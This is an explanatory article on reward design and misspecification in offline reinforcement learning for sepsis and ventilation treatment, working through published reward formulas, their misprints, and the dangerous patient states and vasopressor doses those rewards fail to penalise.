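# Reward misspecification in clinical reinforcement learning: dangerous patient states that simple rewards miss, and learned cost functions that penalise them

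## How a treatment policy is learned from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making a series of decisions, each of which changes the conditions for the next. After each decision, a program receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its rule for choosing to maximise the expected total reward. In intensive care, the decisions are doses or machine settings, and the program learns from the records of past patients. Its rule is called a treatment policy, and it maps the recorded information about a patient to a treatment. Training optimises the policy only for what the reward measures. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between that measure and what clinicians want for the patient. It can produce a policy that scores well but leads to patient states or doses that an intensive care doctor would want to avoid.

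The usual test case is sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by an abnormal response to infection. In septic shock, intravenous fluid alone no longer maintains blood pressure, so patients need vasopressors, drugs that raise it. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluid until it stops helping and then starting a vasopressor if the shock persists. How much of each an individual patient should get is still debated. Both treatments also have delayed effects. For example, fluid that restores circulation today can collect in the tissues and harm organs days later.

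### One patient over twelve hours

In an invented example, a 66-year-old man is in hospital with pneumonia. Staff take his measurements at irregular times, and researchers group these into 4-hour windows, then average or sum the values in each window.

| Window | Mean arterial pressure | Lactate | SOFA score | Fluid given | Highest vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–4 | 58 mmHg | 4.2 mmol/L | 7 | 1,500 mL | none |
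| Hours 4–8 | 61 mmHg | 3.9 mmol/L | 9 | 500 mL | 0.15 µg/kg/min |
| Hours 8–12 | 68 mmHg | 2.6 mmol/L | 8 | 100 mL | 0.10 µg/kg/min |

Lactate rises when tissue runs short of oxygen. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) rates six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each, so the total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher score means worse organ function. Because the score is a sum, two patients who both score 8 may have different organs failing.

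The readings in one row make up the patient's *state*. The table shows three of these readings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) used 48 numbers per window, including age, heart rate, temperature, blood gases, creatinine, platelet count and urine output. The two doses are the *action*. Most studies divide each drug's doses into five levels, one for "none" and four for the quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave, which makes 25 possible actions.

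The actions available to a policy affect how often it recommends each one. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a policy whose only choice was whether to put the patient on a breathing tube. It recommended the tube noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had no other treatment to choose. The excess disappeared when the policy could also choose fluid and vasopressors.

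The sequence of states, actions and rewards over the stay is the man's *trajectory*. In the simplest scheme the reward is zero at every step until the last, then +100 if he survives and −100 if he dies. Other schemes add an intermediate reward, for instance when the SOFA score falls. What the policy has to maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards from step *t* onwards, with later ones counting for less:

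$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the man's stay ended well after the third window, his return calculated from the first would be 0.99² × 100, or about 98, with γ at 0.99, and 49 with γ at 0.7. A reward fourteen steps away keeps 87% of its weight at 0.99 and less than 1% at 0.7. The AI Clinician, the best-known system for sepsis, used 0.99, so that a late death counts almost as heavily as an early one. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), also on sepsis, used 0.7 to stress immediate and short-term effects. If survival were the only reward, a policy trained with the lower value would take almost no account of how the first doses of a long stay affect it.

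Two further quantities connect the return to a choice of dose. The *state value* V(s) is the return to expect from state *s* if a given policy makes all decisions from there on. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the patient first receives action *a* and the policy takes over afterwards. For the best possible policy, the action values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which *s′* is the next state and *a′* any action available there:

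$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Q-learning, the method used in much of this work, turns the equation into a procedure. The man's second window provides one example: a state, the dose he got, a reward of zero, and the next state. The program looks up its current estimate for the best dose in the next state, say 60, multiplies it by 0.99, and moves its estimate for the second window's dose towards 59.4. After many passes over tens of thousands of such examples, the estimates for early decisions also reflect the +100 or −100 at the end of each stay. The finished policy picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state.

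### The records

Most of the real trajectories come from MIMIC-III, the third version of the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers select adults who meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2. They identify suspected infections from records of antibiotics plus a laboratory culture.

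These records became the standard test largely because other people could use them. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Imperial College London hosts the code, and researchers apply to the database's owners for the data. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues counted well over a dozen preprints that had built on the same sepsis dataset by March 2019. They also concede that 4-hour steps are "quite coarse", a compromise between how often hospitals record data and how fast patients change. For example, a patient whose blood pressure averages 65 mmHg over four hours may have spent half an hour at 50.

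The set-up has changed little since. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to propose treatments but keeps MIMIC-III, the 4-hour steps and the 25 actions. *medR* (2026) uses the newer MIMIC-IV, again with 25 actions.

Studies that use the same database can still select different patients. Raghu and colleagues had 17,898 patients, of whom 13% died in hospital. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) extracted 19,611 from the same source and counted fewer than 10% as non-survivors, and the *medR* cohort has 7,501. Scores from such papers are therefore not directly comparable.

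### Learning without trying

In a game or a simulator, a reinforcement learning program learns the effect of an action by taking it. If it overestimates the value of a move, it makes the move, loses, and corrects the estimate. Researchers can't let a half-trained policy experiment with vasopressors on patients, so the policy is learned *offline*, from recorded trajectories alone. The record contains only the outcome of the dose that the patient received.

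The Bellman equation causes a problem here because its maximum runs over all 25 actions in the next state, including those that no clinician ever chose for a patient in that condition. The program can only extrapolate the values of these actions, and some of its estimates will be too high. Taking the maximum selects the overestimates, and the update passes them back to earlier states. The records contain no outcomes for these actions that could correct the errors. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) note in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the overestimation occurs even when the recorded decisions were optimal. Pei and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma between imitating clinicians, which keeps a policy close to the evidence but cannot improve on their decisions, and maximising value, which moves the policy towards treatments that the records cannot verify.

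With 25 options at each step, there are 15,625 possible courses of treatment over three steps and about 4 × 10¹⁹ over fourteen. Records from eighteen thousand patients can therefore include only a tiny fraction of the possible fourteen-step courses.

The common remedies keep the policy close to the recorded doses. Some methods lower the estimated value of rare actions, and others forbid them. The developers of the AI Clinician let it choose only among actions that clinicians had taken reasonably often. In 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action. The developers present this as reassuring, and it is somewhat reassuring, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third, clinicians had taken the recommended action at most 5% of the time.

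### The same readings, a different patient

The equations above rely on the Markov assumption that once the current state and action are known, earlier history does not improve the prediction of what happens next. Suppose a second patient, a woman, has exactly the same readings as the man in the third window. His lactate has fallen from 4.2 and he needs less vasopressor than before, while her lactate has risen from 1.4 and her vasopressor dose has been increased twice. A clinician might start to wean him off the drug and look for an untreated source of infection in her, but a policy that uses only the current readings would recommend the same treatment for both.

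Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, plotted the vasopressor doses that physicians gave to patients in the same state. The doses varied, whereas a Markov policy would give a single dose. They attribute the variation to physicians considering the patient's history, which is plausible. But physicians also differ in their habits and see things at the bedside that are not recorded in the database, so the plot alone cannot show how much of the variation is due to history.

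Riachi and colleagues point out that the assumption is harmless in principle, because a state can include a summary of the past. Pei and colleagues, for example, add the highest vasopressor dose and the total fluid so far. But it is hard to know whether the last dose, the cumulative dose, or every dose with its time is enough. Gottesman and colleagues showed that the learned policy can depend heavily on how the state is defined. They sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters, treated the cluster as the state, and learned a policy. They then repeated this four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

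### Wrong reward, thin data, incomplete state

An alarming recommendation from a learned policy has at least three possible causes, which papers do not always distinguish. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask what would fix the problem.

More data does not correct a wrong reward. A policy learned from perfect records, with a complete state but a reward for blood pressure, would learn to improve blood pressure whether or not patients lived longer. Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which treatment that improved short-term measures such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation was associated with worse long-term survival, and they recall senior clinicians' warning to juniors about "making the numbers look good".

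Thin data is a separate problem, which more varied records would help to fix. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which makes no clinical sense. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, but the records contained little evidence of how much worse they would have done without it.

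Researchers disagree about the cause in this case. Raghu and colleagues, whose policy also parted from physicians at SOFA scores above 15, blamed the small number of data points there. Riachi and colleagues also blame the reward, because Raghu's version penalised high SOFA scores and so made treating the sickest patients look unrewarding. Yet Gottesman and colleagues describe a reward that depended only on whether the patient survived or died at the end. If the tendency appears without a SOFA term, that term cannot be necessary for it, and a lack of records looks like the better explanation.

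An incomplete state causes errors that neither a better reward nor more records of the same kind will remove. Ren and Liao (2026) give an example in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, staff withdraw vasopressors, but the records in their study have no label for that decision. The data therefore contain an unexplained pattern of very ill patients getting less treatment.

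Ren and Liao raised the lactate values given to a model trained to imitate clinicians and held its other inputs fixed. The model's treatment intensity fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, where guidelines call for more support. A second model, which was not given past doses and differed in several other ways, raised treatment by about 10%. Labels are missing, so Ren and Liao cannot prove that comfort care explains the fall. But a badly chosen reward is an unlikely cause, because the first model was trained to match clinicians' doses.

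The records can also omit treatments. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) reports that accounting for these hidden actions may change how sepsis policies compare.

Strictly, only a wrong reward counts as misspecification, and one proposed repair is to add a *cost function*, a second number that measures danger and is kept separate from the reward. It has a cost limit, a ceiling on its expected total, and a policy that exceeds this limit is inadmissible whatever reward it would earn. A penalty subtracted from the reward, however, can be outweighed. Suppose clinicians want to avoid abrupt jumps in the vasopressor dose. If each jump subtracts 3 from the reward, the policy will still make the jump wherever the expected gain is 5.

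The ceiling applies to an average over patients, so a policy can stay within it and still put a few patients in great danger. A cost function also has the other two faults. If it is learned from the same records, as in the Constraint Transformer of Fang and colleagues, it is affected by the same gaps, and it cannot penalise a danger that does not appear in the patient's recorded history.

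## Writing a reward from outcomes and organ-failure scores

Before training, researchers have to decide which rewards the policy will receive and when. The simplest rewards depend only on whether the patient survives. The others are given every four hours and are calculated from a predicted risk of death or a severity score. For these, the choice of formula and weights matters a great deal.

### Survival or death only

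The AI Clinician received +100 for a patient who was alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis and −100 for one who died. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, used the same scheme with 15 in place of 100:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}+R_{\max} & \text{at the last step, if the patient survives}\\ -R_{\max} & \text{at the last step, if the patient dies}\\ 0 & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

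When R_max sets the only rewards, its size does not change which policy is best, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales all returns equally. Its size matters only when a study adds other rewards, because the relative weights then determine how much organ failure counts as much as one death.

A reward for survival depends on which deaths it counts. Raghu and colleagues counted deaths in hospital, reasoning that over three months many things missing from the records could affect whether a patient lives. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counted deaths within 90 days to capture late complications, although their policy sets the ventilator for only the first 72 hours. Both reasons are fair. Counting only hospital deaths misses patients who die a week after discharge.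 With a 90-day count, the reward for three days of treatment also depends on whatever happened in the following 87.

The main argument for an outcome-only reward, made by Riachi and colleagues, is that it is simpler and less prone to misspecification than one built on SOFA. Its expected return also corresponds directly to mortality. With a reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death, and slight discounting, the expected return is about 15(1 − 2*p*) if a fraction *p* of patients die, so a mortality of 13.7% corresponds to a return of about 10.9. Raghu and colleagues used an observed relation between return and mortality to convert their policies' estimated returns into estimated deaths. This conversion no longer works once the reward also includes organ-failure scores.

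The drawback is that the reward is sparse. A record that runs from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it has eighteen windows but only one non-zero reward. If the patient dies, the penalty counts against every dose he received, including the good ones, and the program can tell good doses from bad only by comparing him with many other patients. Raghu's cohort contains 2,315 deaths, and so only 2,315 negative rewards. Raghu and colleagues warn that sparse rewards can make training slow, and they sped it up by replaying the examples on which the program had made its largest errors. Riachi and colleagues add that sparse rewards make estimates of a new policy's value noisier, and that a reward for survival alone cannot account for secondary aims such as a shorter stay.

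### Change in the predicted risk of death

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the distant outcome with a forecast of it. They first trained a small neural network to estimate the probability of death, *f(o)*, from a patient's current readings *o*. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death between one window and the next, *o′*:

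$$r(o,a,o')=\log\frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)}-\log\frac{f(o')}{1-f(o')}$$

A fall in risk from 20% to 10%, or from 90% to 80%, earns a reward of 0.81, while a fall from 50% to 40% earns only 0.41. Peng and colleagues chose log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. The rewards stayed between −3 and 3 across more than 186,000 transitions.

The formula in their paper has an extra factor, *f(o′)*, multiplying the second logarithm, and Riachi and colleagues reprint it that way. The factor is almost certainly a mistake, because it contradicts the description in the text and would penalise a patient whose risk stays at 10% by nearly 2 points every four hours.

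This reward gives a signal at every step, and the data determine how much each reading counts. Peng and colleagues also chose it because they could not evaluate their policies reliably with mortality itself as the objective. They calculated the risk from the patient's current readings alone so that clinicians could interpret it more easily.

The forecast is only moderately accurate, at 73.1% on test data. Riachi and colleagues raise the deeper objection that the risk assigned to a set of readings depends on how clinicians treated the patients who had them. If doctors nearly always correct a certain drop in blood pressure within the hour, most of those patients live, and the network learns to assign the drop a fairly low risk. A policy that left the drop untreated would receive the same low risk estimate.

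### SOFA and lactate

Raghu and colleagues introduced a different intermediate reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, six months after their outcome-only paper. With a prime marking the next window, it is:

$$r=-0.025\,\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA}'=\text{SOFA}>0]-0.125\,(\text{SOFA}'-\text{SOFA})-2\tanh(\text{lactate}'-\text{lactate})$$

The first term subtracts 0.025 when the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed. The second subtracts 0.125 for each point the score rises and adds 0.125 for each point it falls. In the third, tanh roughly equals its input for small changes and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones, so the lactate term cannot add or subtract more than 2. The reward at the last step is +15 for survival or −15 for death.

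This reward makes clinical sense because a doctor would want to see either lactate or the organ-failure score fall. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of weights and chose these so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the final one. They capped the lactate term because the largest changes were far bigger than the average change. Both reasons concern the size of the rewards and don't address how much lactate should count relative to organ failure.

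With lactate in mmol/L, a rise of 1 lowers the reward by 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. SOFA would have to rise by about 12 points, half of its scale, to lower the reward as much, so in practice the reward depends mostly on changes in lactate.

The man with pneumonia from the previous section shows the effect. Between his first and second windows, his SOFA score rises from 7 to 9, which lowers the reward by 0.25, and his lactate falls from 4.2 to 3.9, which raises it by 0.58. The treatment in his first window therefore receives a reward of +0.33, although his organ function has clearly worsened.

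Raghu and colleagues' reward formula hardly penalises high SOFA scores, although they describe it as doing so. The penalty is 0.025 per window whether a score stays at 2 or at 20. Their policy undertreated the sickest patients, and the reason is disputed. Riachi and colleagues report a suggestion by Gottesman and colleagues that the penalty on high scores was partly responsible, but because that penalty is so small, sparse data is the more likely cause.

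Other papers reused the formula. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh kept the weights and the reasons for them in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) lists the same three weights, but its printed formula applies the lactate weight to SOFA as well. Used as printed, the formula would raise the penalty per SOFA point from 0.125 to 2.

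*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deliberately changes the balance between SOFA and lactate. It subtracts 0.1 for every point of the current SOFA score and 1 for every point of increase, keeps the lactate weight at 2, and gives ±25 at the end. A lactate rise of 1 is now penalised as much as a SOFA rise of 1.5 points, instead of 12. This paper also has a misprint, since its formula subtracts the next lactate value from itself, which would make the lactate term zero for every patient. Anyone reproducing these rewards should check the code as well as the paper.

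### SOFA alone

For their sepsis experiments with the Constraint Transformer, Fang and colleagues used a reward without lactate, which they credit to a 2022 paper by Huang, Cao and Rahmani:

$$r=-0.25\tanh(\text{SOFA}-6)-0.2\,(\text{SOFA}'-\text{SOFA})$$

They set the cut-off at 6 because mortality rises sharply above that score. The first term changes quickly from a reward to a penalty around the cut-off. A score of 5 adds 0.19 per window, a score of 7 subtracts 0.19, and any score from about 9 upwards subtracts 0.25. Unlike the SOFA and lactate reward, this one penalises staying ill.

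The formula as Fang and colleagues print it has no term for survival or death. A patient whose score stays at 12 adds a penalty of 0.25 in every window, and the penalties stop if he dies. Training a policy on this formula alone would favour keeping him alive longer only if his score was likely to fall.

The table applies the sepsis rewards, with the misprints corrected, to the man's three windows. For the log-odds reward, his predicted risk of death is assumed to be 30%, then 35%, then 25%.

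| Reward | For treatment in hours 0–4 | For treatment in hours 4–8 | At the end, if he survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival or death only | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Change in log-odds of death | −0.23 | +0.48 | none |
| SOFA and lactate, 2017 weights | +0.33 | +1.85 | +15 |
| SOFA and lactate, 2022 weights | −2.12 | +1.82 | +25 |
| SOFA alone | −0.59 | −0.05 | none |

The 2017 and 2022 weights use the same measurements, but only one set scores the first four hours as good. In the second step, the patient's SOFA score, lactate and blood pressure all improve, yet the SOFA-only reward is slightly negative because he started the step with a SOFA score of 9.

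Rewards of this kind are still in use. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MedGym, a set of simulated treatment tasks. Its sepsis task bases the reward on a smoothed SOFA score. The stated reason is that SOFA suits step-by-step evaluation better than an outcome that arrives only at the end.

The same paper notes that the circulation part of the SOFA score depends on the vasopressor dose, so any reward based on SOFA reflects the treatment as well as the patient. Starting a vasopressor can raise the score, and so lower the reward, even when the drug is working. The man received his first vasopressor in the second window, which accounts for part of his rise from 7 to 9.

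A severity score is also a poor reward when the policy cannot change it. Riachi and colleagues discuss a 2019 study in which Cheng and colleagues trained a policy to decide when to order blood tests, with SOFA among the objectives. Ordering a test does not improve organ function. Doctors test the sickest patients most often, and these patients' scores stay high, so frequent testing looks harmful in the records.

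### APACHE II for ventilation

Kondrup and colleagues wrote the corresponding reward for mechanical ventilation. They used APACHE II, a severity score that adds up how far a patient's readings lie from the healthy range. The policy receives +1 or −1 at the end, according to whether the patient is alive at 90 days, and at every other step:

$$r=\frac{A_{t+1}-A_t}{\max_A-\min_A}$$

Here *A* is a modified score, and dividing by its full range keeps the reward small. Kondrup and colleagues removed the inspired oxygen fraction because the policy controls it. With it included, the policy could have earned reward by choosing a normal-looking oxygen setting for a patient who needed more. They removed respiratory rate for a similar reason, and haematocrit because too many values were missing. That left nine variables, including temperature, heart rate, blood pH and creatinine. The sepsis rewards above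 use SOFA, which includes the vasopressor dose that the policy controls.

As printed, the formula rewards deterioration. A higher APACHE II score means a sicker patient, so the later score minus the earlier one is positive when the patient gets worse. Fang and colleagues print the same formula for their ventilation experiments, but they did not introduce the sign by miscopying, because the original paper has it too. Both papers describe the opposite intention. Kondrup and colleagues say that the reward encourages continuous improvement in the patient's vital signs, which requires the earlier score minus the later one.

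The printed formula is therefore wrong for its stated purpose in both papers. The results of Kondrup and colleagues offer a clue about whether the training code was also wrong.

### When an intermediate reward leaves the best policy unchanged

An intermediate reward can be a teaching aid that helps the program learn sooner which treatments save lives. It can also become a goal in its own right, so that the policy gives up some survival for a better score. Ng and colleagues found in 1999 a form that guarantees the first, called *potential-based shaping*, and Riachi and colleagues apply it to healthcare. The designer picks any function Φ of the patient's state, called the potential, and adds to the original reward:

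$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The guarantee follows from adding up these extra rewards over a stay. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the stay is over, the total is −Φ(s₀). It depends only on the patient's condition at the start, which no treatment can change. In any given state, all 25 action values shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

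With a potential of −0.125 times the SOFA score and γ at 0.99, the man's scores of 7, 9 and 8 bring extra rewards of −0.24, +0.14 and +1.00 if he leaves intensive care after his third window. The last reward is large because the potential returns to zero at the end. After discounting, the three add up to 0.875. A patient who went from 7 to 12 to 15 and then died would receive −0.61, −0.36 and +1.88, which also add up to 0.875 after discounting. The extra rewards give the program early feedback on improvement or decline, but they add the same amount to both patients' totals, so only the reward for survival separates the two.

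The rewards in this section depart from that form to different degrees. Riachi and colleagues say that Raghu's and Peng's rewards do not fit it, and examining the terms shows where they differ.

The SOFA-change terms are close to potential-based shaping, but they omit γ, which has the same effect as adding a small penalty for being ill. With a weight of 0.125 and γ at 0.99, the extra penalty for a patient with a SOFA score of 10 is about 0.01 per window. The omission matters more in the ventilation reward, because Kondrup and colleagues trained with γ at 0.75. Even with the sign corrected, the penalty for a patient in the middle of the APACHE range would be about 0.13 per window, compared with a final reward of 1. These rewards also omit the correction at the end of the stay that would cancel the reward for a good last score, so a policy keeps that reward whether or not the patient lives.

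The lactate term departs much further, because the cap applies to each change separately. If lactate jumps by 4 in one window and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, it ends where it began, but the term subtracts 2.00 for the jump and adds 6.09 for the four falls. The net gain of about 4 is more than a quarter of the reward for survival. A patient whose lactate never changed would get nothing from this term. Applying the cap to the lactate level, and then taking the difference between windows, would remove the gain.

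Peng and colleagues include no separate reward for survival, which creates a different problem. Without discounting, their total reward is the log-odds of death in the first window minus the log-odds in the last. The policy learns to lower patients' predicted risk, and a death changes the total only if it was reflected in that prediction. Their predictor could still serve as a potential added to a survival reward, and Riachi and colleagues suggest a risk estimate of this kind.

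Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy for the original reward unchanged, so it also preserves any fault in that reward. The guarantee assumes correct action values, so a program that estimates them from limited records may learn a different policy after shaping, which could be better or worse. A potential speeds up learning only if it reflects which states are actually promising, so the designer still needs clinical knowledge.

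### What happens when only the reward changes

Sepsis papers tend to change the reward together with the patients, the algorithm or the definition of the state, so it is hard to tell what effect the reward had. Kondrup and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for ventilation by training the same algorithm on the same records twice, once with the survival reward alone and once with the APACHE reward added. They then scored both policies on survival only.

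The survival-only policy had an estimated value of 0.729 (standard error 0.002), compared with 0.743 (standard error 0.005) for the policy with the intermediate reward and 0.502 for the physicians. The survival-only policy therefore had nearly all of the estimated advantage over physicians, 0.227 out of 0.241, without the APACHE term. Adding the term gave a small further gain of 0.014, which is a statistical estimate from past records. A single average for survival also does not show which dangerous states or doses each policy leads to.

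The comparison also suggests that the sign is more likely a misprint than a mistake in training. For a patient ventilated for the full 72 hours, the outcome comes seventeen steps after the first window. With γ at 0.75, it keeps less than 1% of its weight there, so the intermediate reward would dominate the early decisions. If training had rewarded rising APACHE scores, the program's estimated survival should have dropped, but it rose slightly. The code would be better evidence than this inference.

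Riachi and colleagues describe another comparison, by Yu and colleagues (2019), that varied only the reward's weights. The policy decided when to take patients off the ventilator and how much sedative to give. Its reward had seven weights, covering unstable vital signs, time on the ventilator, and failed attempts to remove the breathing tube. One version used weights inferred from clinicians' decisions, one set all seven weights equal, and three used random weights.

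The inferred weights produced a policy that matched clinicians' sedative doses 54.2% of the time, compared with 53.5% for equal weights, even though the two sets of weights were very different. Random weights did much worse. Riachi and colleagues suggest that the objectives overlap, since a failed removal of the tube also upsets the vital signs and adds hours on the ventilator. If so, a policy's agreement with clinicians is enough to rule out some bad weights but not to identify the right ones.

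## Checking which dangerous states the reward overlooks

A reward can rise with survival on average and still be nearly equal for two patients when one is in far more danger. Researchers can find many such cases by arithmetic, before they train a policy. They invent two short trajectories that any intensive care doctor would rank in the same order, calculate the reward for each, and compare the rewards with that ranking.

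### Penalties that level off

The SOFA-only reward that Fang and colleagues used contains the term −0.25 tanh(SOFA − 6), which flattens quickly as scores rise above 6. A score of 8 subtracts 0.241 in each 4-hour window, and a score of 20 subtracts 0.250. The penalties differ by only 0.009, although a patient at 8 is seriously ill and one at 20 has most organ systems at or near their worst rating. Between scores of 5 and 7, the difference is 0.381. The sharp rise in mortality above 6 is a good reason for a steep penalty there, but not for a flat one from 9 upwards.

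The reward's other term, 0.2 for each point of change, partly makes up for this. When a patient worsens from 8 to 20, the reward falls by 2.4, but only once, however long the patient then stays at 20. Suppose two patients enter with a score of 20 and have a score of 8 after eighteen windows, but one improves in the first window and the other in the last. Both gain 2.4 for the improvement. The second patient spends 68 more hours at 20 but, without discounting, loses only 0.15 more than the first, which is less than the penalty for a one-point rise.

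The cap on the lactate penalty in Raghu and colleagues' 2017 reward has the same effect. A rise of 3 mmol/L in one window subtracts 1.99 from the reward, and a rise of 10 mmol/L subtracts 2.00.

The SOFA score itself also has ceilings, because each organ system can add at most 4 points. Bilirubin, which builds up in the blood when the liver fails, has cut-offs at 1.2, 2, 6 and 12 mg/dL. A patient whose bilirubin climbs from 13 to 30 mg/dL keeps the same liver score, so no choice of weights in the reward can recover the difference.

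### Swings that cancel out

Rewards based on changes have a different fault, because a recovery can cancel the penalty for a dangerous deterioration. Under the 2017 reward, with constant lactate and no discounting, a patient whose SOFA score goes 8, 14, 8, 14, 8 loses 0.75 for each rise and regains 0.75 for each fall, for a total of 0. A patient who stays at 8 loses 0.025 in each of the four steps for not improving, for a total of −0.1. The patient who twice came close to multiple organ failure therefore gets the higher total reward. Discounting at 0.99 changes the totals to −0.015 and −0.099 but keeps the same order.

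The final reward of +15 for survival or −15 for death limits this problem. A death scores 30 points less than a survival, so one extra death per 300 patients caused by the swings would cancel the advantage of 0.1. However, the program still has to learn about that extra death from sparse data, while it receives the intermediate reward in every window.

The SOFA-only reward, as Fang and colleagues print it, has no such correction. It gives the swinging patient a total of −0.982 and the steady one −0.964. The order is now right, but the gap of 0.018 is too small to influence a policy much.

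Changes in different organs can also cancel out within a single window. If a patient's kidney score improves from 3 to 1 while the brain score worsens from 1 to 3, the SOFA total stays the same. A doctor would want to know at once why the patient was losing consciousness, but the 2017 reward subtracts 0.025, just as if nothing had changed.

### Dangers outside the score

SOFA does not include lactate, so if lactate rises from 2 to 8 mmol/L while the organ scores hold steady, the SOFA-only reward stays the same, whereas the 2017 reward falls by 2. The ventilation reward similarly omits airway pressure, which is not among the nine readings left in its modified APACHE II score. A ventilator setting that injures the lungs therefore lowers the reward only after other readings have deteriorated.

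In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) track some dangers separately from the reward in their simulated sepsis task, because the reward alone may not penalise these states enough. Their safety cost counts how many of three limits a patient has crossed at a given moment: lactate of 4 mmol/L or more, blood oxygen saturation of 88% or less, and a ceiling on the vasopressor dose.

Their results contain a possible example. The study compared policies that could change treatment only at fixed intervals with policies that also chose when to change it, using simulators of 70 patients held out from training. For policies trained on groups of similar patients, choosing the timing improved the average SOFA score from 7.23 to 7.16 but reduced the share of time with lactate in the safe range from 91.45% to 88.37%. For policies trained on one patient at a time, SOFA improved from 6.41 to 6.20,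 while safe time fell from 97.46% to 95.99%. For policies trained on the whole population, both measures improved slightly.

These differences are small compared with the variation between patients (a standard deviation of 13 to 29 percentage points for safe time), and Wang and colleagues trained each policy only once. So the figures do not establish that improving SOFA scores made lactate worse. It is still worth reporting the two separately, because a single SOFA-based number would have counted all three changes as improvements.

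### Vasopressor doses inside the SOFA score

SOFA scores circulation partly by vasopressor dose, but it groups doses into bands, so the reward cannot distinguish between doses in the same band. In the original score, a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg without any vasopressor scores 1 point. Low-dose dopamine, or any dose of dobutamine, scores 2. Norepinephrine, the usual first-choice vasopressor, scores 3 at doses up to 0.1 µg/kg/min and 4 at any higher dose.

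A patient with an untreated pressure of 45 mmHg therefore scores 1 for circulation. If 0.15 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine restores the pressure to 70, the same patient scores 4. The change term of the SOFA-only reward subtracts 0.6 for this three-point rise, although the drug worked as intended. Raising the dose tenfold, to 1.5 µg/kg/min, leaves the circulation score at 4. The reward penalises starting the drug but adds no direct penalty for raising the dose to an extreme, which is close to the reverse of good practice for a patient in shock.

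The reward doesn't penalise abrupt dose changes, for the same reason. It penalises a jump from no drug to 0.95 only as much as a cautious start at 0.15, and it doesn't penalise a jump from 0.15 to 0.95 at all. A high dose can still lower the reward if it harms other organs and their scores rise in later windows, but the program has to learn about that harm from the records, which contain few such doses.

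The 2025 revision of the score, SOFA-2, widened the bands. The combined dose of norepinephrine and epinephrine now scores 2 points up to 0.2 µg/kg/min, 3 points up to 0.4, and 4 points above that. This separates moderate doses better, but a dose of 0.5 still scores the same as a dose of 1.5. Wang and colleagues start the top band of their adapted score at 0.25 and add a separate penalty that grows with the dose, so their reward distinguishes a high dose from an extreme one.

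### An audit of recommended doses

Fang and colleagues checked what a policy trained in this way recommends. They used an earlier sepsis method by Huang, Cao and Rahmani, based on the deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) algorithm. DDPG outputs a dose on a continuous scale instead of choosing among 25 combinations. One neural network outputs the dose, a second estimates its value, and training moves the first network's output towards the dose with the highest estimated value.

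They counted how often the vasopressor dose, or its change from one window to the next, exceeded two limits:

| µg/kg/min | Physicians | DDPG policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% |
| Change above 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% |
| Change above 0.9 | 1.88% | 20.62% |

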